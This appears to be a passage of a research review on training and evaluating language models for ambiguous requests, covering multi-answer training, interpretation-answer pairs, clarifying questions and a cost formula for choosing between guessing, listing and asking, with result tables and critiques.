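In one of the paper's examples, a 61-year-old man is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The trained model suggested pulmonary embolism with a confidence of 0.45, pneumonia with 0.35 and tuberculosis with 0.20. The dataset lists nine plausible diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The score is therefore 2 for the correct answers, minus a penalty of (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3, or 0.42, for a total of 1.58.

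The researchers compared this training with ordinary training for a single answer. The table shows results without stated confidences for medical diagnosis and for short programming tasks:

| Method | Diagnosis: share of answers correct | Diagnosis: first answer correct | Coding: correct programs out of three | Coding: first program correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, prompted for three | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
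| Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Trained for one answer, prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.35 | 0.49 |

On diagnosis, the set of answers improved, but the first answer got worse. The new training doesn't seem to have caused this, since prompting the single-answer model for three diagnoses also lowered first-answer accuracy to 0.42.

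The two diagnosis columns probably use different standards. If the first answer were right 42% of the time by the other column's standard, the other two would have to be right about 97% of the time to bring the average to 79%. First-answer accuracy may count only one leading diagnosis as correct. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. An appendix on sets of different sizes gives 68% correct answers for sets of three, which would be almost the same as prompting alone, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from 79%.

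On coding, the first program's score also rose, from 0.29 to 0.49. Single-answer training was a weak baseline here, because the model did slightly better without extra training when prompted for three programs. The new method also used less computation because the model reasoned only once. Three diagnoses took 677 tokens instead of 1,191, and three programs took 235 instead of 512.

A third test used HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary passages removed. Each question still had one correct answer, but the model often had to guess. Training the model to return several answers at once raised the score for correct answers to 0.27, compared with 0.17 for separate samples and 0.23 for prompting alone. First-answer accuracy stayed at 0.19.

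The penalty made stated confidence much more accurate on diagnosis. For the first answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 without the penalty and 0.01 with it. On the HotpotQA questions, the gap fell only from 0.38 to 0.31. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though all three answers were wrong more than 70% of the time.

### What counting correct answers leaves out

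Although this reward scores a whole set, it can have the same flaw that Cooper found in the probability ranking principle. Its average value is the sum of the answers' probabilities of being correct, so in Cooper's example s1 and s2 score higher than s1 and s10, even though only the second pair serves everyone. The ban on repeated answers doesn't prevent this, because s1 and s2 are different documents.

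Under the ranked bandits rule, s2 would earn nothing after s1, and s10 would earn one third. The two rewards agree when each user accepts only one answer, because a set then can't contain two correct answers for the same user. The HotpotQA test meets this condition, but the diagnosis test does not.

In the coding results, two programs counted as different if their code had a different structure, even if they used the same method. In the paper's example, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. One of the trained model's three programs turns each number into text and compares the lengths, and another repeatedly divides by ten. The third also compares text lengths but stores the intermediate results differently. A user who only wants a working program gains nothing from having all three.

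The confidence penalty may be more useful for ambiguous requests than the researchers' tests suggest. If the training data contained many people's requests for "UPS", each labeled with the meaning that person had in mind, the most accurate confidences would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shares of people who meant each thing. The model would therefore learn to state the intent distribution. Puri and colleagues did not try this, which would require records of users' intents that chatbot datasets lack.

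### Pairing each answer with an interpretation

A list of bare answers can be hard to use because readers may not see why the answers differ. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to pair each answer with an interpretation, with at most five pairs per response. In one example, a passage covers Silesia, a region of Central Europe. After a question about when Bohemia ruled there, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" The possible answers include Greater Moravia if the user means Bohemia's predecessor, the early Polish state if they mean its successor, and the Holy Roman Empire if they mean the ruler in the 14th century.

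The training data needs only the correct answers. People often supply these without trying, when several annotators answer the same question differently. To score a response, the software first matches the model's answers with the reference answers. It can use each answer only once and picks the matching with the highest total similarity. For text, similarity depends on how many words two answers share. Suppose the model gives the three answers on the left, with the chosen matches in bold:

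| Model's answer | Greater Moravia | early Polish state | Holy Roman Empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Moravia | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Moravia | 0.67 | 0 | **0** |
| Polish state | 0 | **0.80** | 0 |

The total is 1.80. For an ambiguous request, the reward is recall, which is the total divided by the number of reference answers, or 0.60 here. "Moravia" adds nothing to the total because a better answer is already matched to the same reference answer. If the model had written "Holy Roman Empire" instead, the reward would have been 0.93.

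For a clear request, the reward is precision, the same total divided by the number of answers the model gave. A correct answer alone earns 1, but only a third if the model adds two others. For an ambiguous request, a wrong extra answer doesn't lower the reward, so training encourages the model to give all five answers. The two rewards are essentially the coverage and validity that Wu and Bodhwani define for opinions, each applied to a different kind of request.

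### Results on three datasets

Saparina and Lapata trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with a variant of GRPO. They tested it on three datasets:

- Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage, like the one about Silesia.
- Ambrosia, the dataset used earlier to test diverse sampling, contains database requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers.
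- AmbiQT is a second set of database requests, on which the researchers tested the model trained on Ambrosia without further training.

The table shows full coverage, the percentage of ambiguous requests for which a response included every reference answer:

| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, prompted for interpretations | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Model with 235 billion parameters, same prompt | 45.5 | 18.3 | 38.2 |
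| Same model, trained to imitate reference answers | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 |
| Same model, trained with the rewards | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 |

Imitation worked fairly well on Ambrosia, but only training with the rewards transferred to the other database requests. On Ambrosia, the small trained model did far better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which reached at most 16.0%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 14.5%. The researchers only prompted these two large models, and both have since been replaced.

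Drawing more samples with an ordinary prompt was much less effective than training the model to return several answers. Full coverage on Abg-CoQA rose from 10.6% with one sample to 17.9% with five and 18.7% with ten. On Ambrosia it stayed at zero because the model kept choosing the same reading. A model trained to list answers without interpretations reached 61.8% on Abg-CoQA and 71.8% on Ambrosia, so writing out the interpretations added little to coverage. Their main use is to help people choose. Human annotators judged that the interpretation fitted its answer in about 91% of 172 sampled pairs.

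The model's weak point is clear requests. On Abg-CoQA, only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions were correct, about the same as before training, because it often added readings that nobody had in mind. Only about 11% of the Abg-CoQA training questions are ambiguous, but the researchers repeated them until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. When they kept the original mix, precision on clear questions rose to 82.1%, but full coverage on ambiguous ones fell from 61.0% to 15.5%. Developers have to decide whether extra answers or missing ones matter more to users, most of whom may be sending clear requests.

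Even on ambiguous requests, the model sometimes repeated itself. Four of its five readings of the request about films had the same meaning. Software can remove such copies from database requests by running the queries and comparing the results, which is much more reliable than comparing embeddings. Ordinary text has no equivalent test. Word overlap gives "Poland" no credit as a match for "the early Polish state", so the researchers used an LLM judge for the final scores on Abg-CoQA.

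The datasets also make the task easier than a query like "jaguar" with no context would be. Each request comes with a passage or database that limits its possible readings, and the ambiguous requests in Abg-CoQA and Ambrosia have between two and three answers on average.

### One long answer

Earlier researchers had tried to cover every reading in ordinary prose. AmbigQA, a dataset that Min and others published in 2020, contains questions people had typed into Google and pairs each possible answer with a more specific version of the question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) report in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that AmbigQA's annotators found about 56% of the questions ambiguous, and that the ambiguous ones in the test set have 3.7 answers on average. ASQA, which followed in 2022, adds long answers that each cover the different readings of a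 question.

The 56% is far above the 16% that search researchers estimated, largely because AmbigQA uses a broader definition of ambiguity. It counts questions that leave out a date, a place or the version of a film, many of which would be called underspecified in this report. The listed readings are also not always plausible, as Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*. They kept only the questions on which a language model agreed with the annotators.

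A long answer works well when the readings are few and the answers short. For the AmbigQA question of how many national basketball championships Louisville has, a single sentence can give the numbers for both the men's and women's teams. But about 7% of the dataset's questions have more than five readings, and one has 41. Saparina and Lapata add that long answers are hard for other software to use, and that some readings cannot be combined, such as two database queries that return different films.

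### Asking the user

Search engines have long offered related searches, which take less effort from users than a clarifying question. With the related searches that Santos and colleagues collected, users can narrow a query with one click, or ignore the suggestions if they are happy with the original results. Researchers have also built datasets for search systems that ask clarifying questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, mention Qulac and its extension ClariQ, which pair conversational queries with suitable questions and replies. Crowd workers supplied the data, so it can be used to teach a system what to ask, but it doesn't show how many real search users would reply.

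Language models rarely ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked simply to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask for clarification even less often.

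The gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models called many clear questions ambiguous too, so some of their correct judgments reflect a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. The study also sorted responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a response that listed several readings would have counted as an answer. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

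Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest that post-training discourages clarifying questions because raters judge a single response, and a question looks incomplete next to a confident answer even if it would lead to a better one. They therefore scored each question by simulating the rest of the conversation. Simulated users with different intents replied to the question, and the model then answered each of them. The question's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected, while a direct answer's score was the share it satisfied immediately. If two users mean different sports by "football", a direct answer could satisfy at most one of them, but a good question could satisfy both. Ties went to the direct answer.

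They trained three small models this way. When Llama 3 always answered directly, its final answers scored 24.8 out of 100 for how well they matched the expected ones. A version that always asked a question first scored 30.9 when its questions had been rated by a standard reward model, and 36.5 when they had been rated using the simulated conversations. A version that could choose between asking and answering scored 29.1 and asked a little more than half the time.

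Asking the user a question also raised the score on unambiguous requests, from 31.2 to 42.9, but this gain calls for some caution. GPT-4 simulated the user and knew the expected answer when it wrote its reply. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining ones could still have included hints that real users, who usually don't know the answer, couldn't give.

Saparina and Lapata compared asking clarifying questions with their own method, which lists the interpretations at once, again using simulated users. Asking first produced every reference answer for at most 55.3% of ambiguous requests on Abg-CoQA and 63.4% on Ambrosia, compared with 61.0% and 74.1% for listing. Some questions were about the wrong ambiguity, and some simulated replies did not resolve the ambiguity. The comparison favors lists because it counts how many interpretations a method covers but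 ignores the effort of reading past the ones a user didn't mean. Saparina and Lapata suggest combining the two approaches by having the model offer its interpretations as multiple-choice options and also accept a reply in the user's own words.

A clarifying question is also a waste of time if the model can't use the reply. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives four conditions for asking: a direct answer would have been wrong, the user can answer the question, the model could not have succeeded without the reply, and it can answer correctly once the meaning is clear. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has a different answer for each version of the film. Asking which version the user means helps little if the model can name the actor in only one of them.

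### When to guess, list or ask

Berant and colleagues compare the three options with a single formula:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

Here α is the penalty for asking the user a question, and β is the penalty for each extra word the user reads or hears. A question that would raise expected accuracy by δ is worth asking when α is less than δ. A list with m extra words is worth giving when β × m is less than the accuracy the list adds.

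For "UPS", suppose each answer fully satisfies the people who want that meaning. A guess about the parcel service satisfies 60% of users. Adding the power supply satisfies 90%, and adding the university satisfies everyone, as does asking first. The results then depend on the two costs:

| Cost of each extra meaning | Cost of a question | Guess | List two | List three | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
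| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.88 | **0.96** | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | **0.90** |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The first row might describe someone reading on a large screen, who can easily skip a paragraph, and the third someone using a voice assistant, who has to listen to every meaning. The share of users who want each meaning matters as much as the effort a response demands of them. If 95% of users wanted the parcel service, neither a list nor a question could gain more than 0.05 over a guess, and a guess would score highest in three of the four rows.

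The formula counts a wrong guess as a complete failure, but many users would correct it. Guessing then makes extra work only for the 40% who wanted something else, whereas everyone has to answer a clarifying question. Suppose a correction takes as much effort as answering a question plus reading one unwanted meaning. In the first row, guessing then scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.12, or 0.95, which is higher than asking and nearly equal to the full list. In the third row, it scores 0.86, and asking still scores slightly higher.

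This applies only if users notice the mistake, as they would with "UPS". Someone who receives a list of films may never learn that the model applied the budget limit to both genres. Giving several answers or asking what the user meant is more valuable for requests like this, even when one reading is fairly likely.

Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, to choose among the options. The prompt stated the two costs, which varied between conversations, and a second copy of the model played the user. The researchers found which sequence of actions earned the most at each pair of costs and trained the model on the best examples. They tested it on AmbigQA and on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents that the model could read. These are the average rewards for ambiguous requests, with accuracy measured from 0 to 100:

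| Policy | AmbigQA | PACIFIC |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 1.3 | 42.4 |
| Always list | −46.5 | −21.4 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.6 | 45.5 |
| Prompted model chooses | −34.5 | 11.5 |
| Prompted model reasons, then chooses | −20.1 | 33.0 |
| Trained model chooses | 6.6 | 54.3 |

Listing did so badly partly because the researchers set some very high penalties for length. The highest was 5 points per word, so ten extra words lost 50 points. The trained model asked less when the penalty for questions was higher and listed less when the penalty for words was higher, including at values it had not seen in training. The prompted model did not adjust in this way, and on AmbigQA it asked more as the penalty for questions rose.

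Results on the two datasets also show why a model must be able to use the user's reply. Always asking a clarifying question raised accuracy by only 2 points on AmbigQA, where the model had to answer from memory and often didn't know the facts. It raised accuracy by more than 10 points on PACIFIC, where the answer was in the document. If 5 points were deducted for the burden on the user, asking would still be worthwhile on PACIFIC but not on AmbigQA.

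In training, the researchers treated all interpretations of a request as equally likely, as TREC did with its subtopics. This undervalues guessing, since a guess about "UPS" would seem to satisfy a third of users instead of 60%, and a model trained this way would ask clarifying questions and list several answers too often. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead weights each interpretation by its estimated probability when calculating the value of answering immediately. For this to work, the estimates would have to match what users mean, and the penalties for making users read or reply would have to match how much they mind. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring the penalties from users' feedback but leave this to later work.
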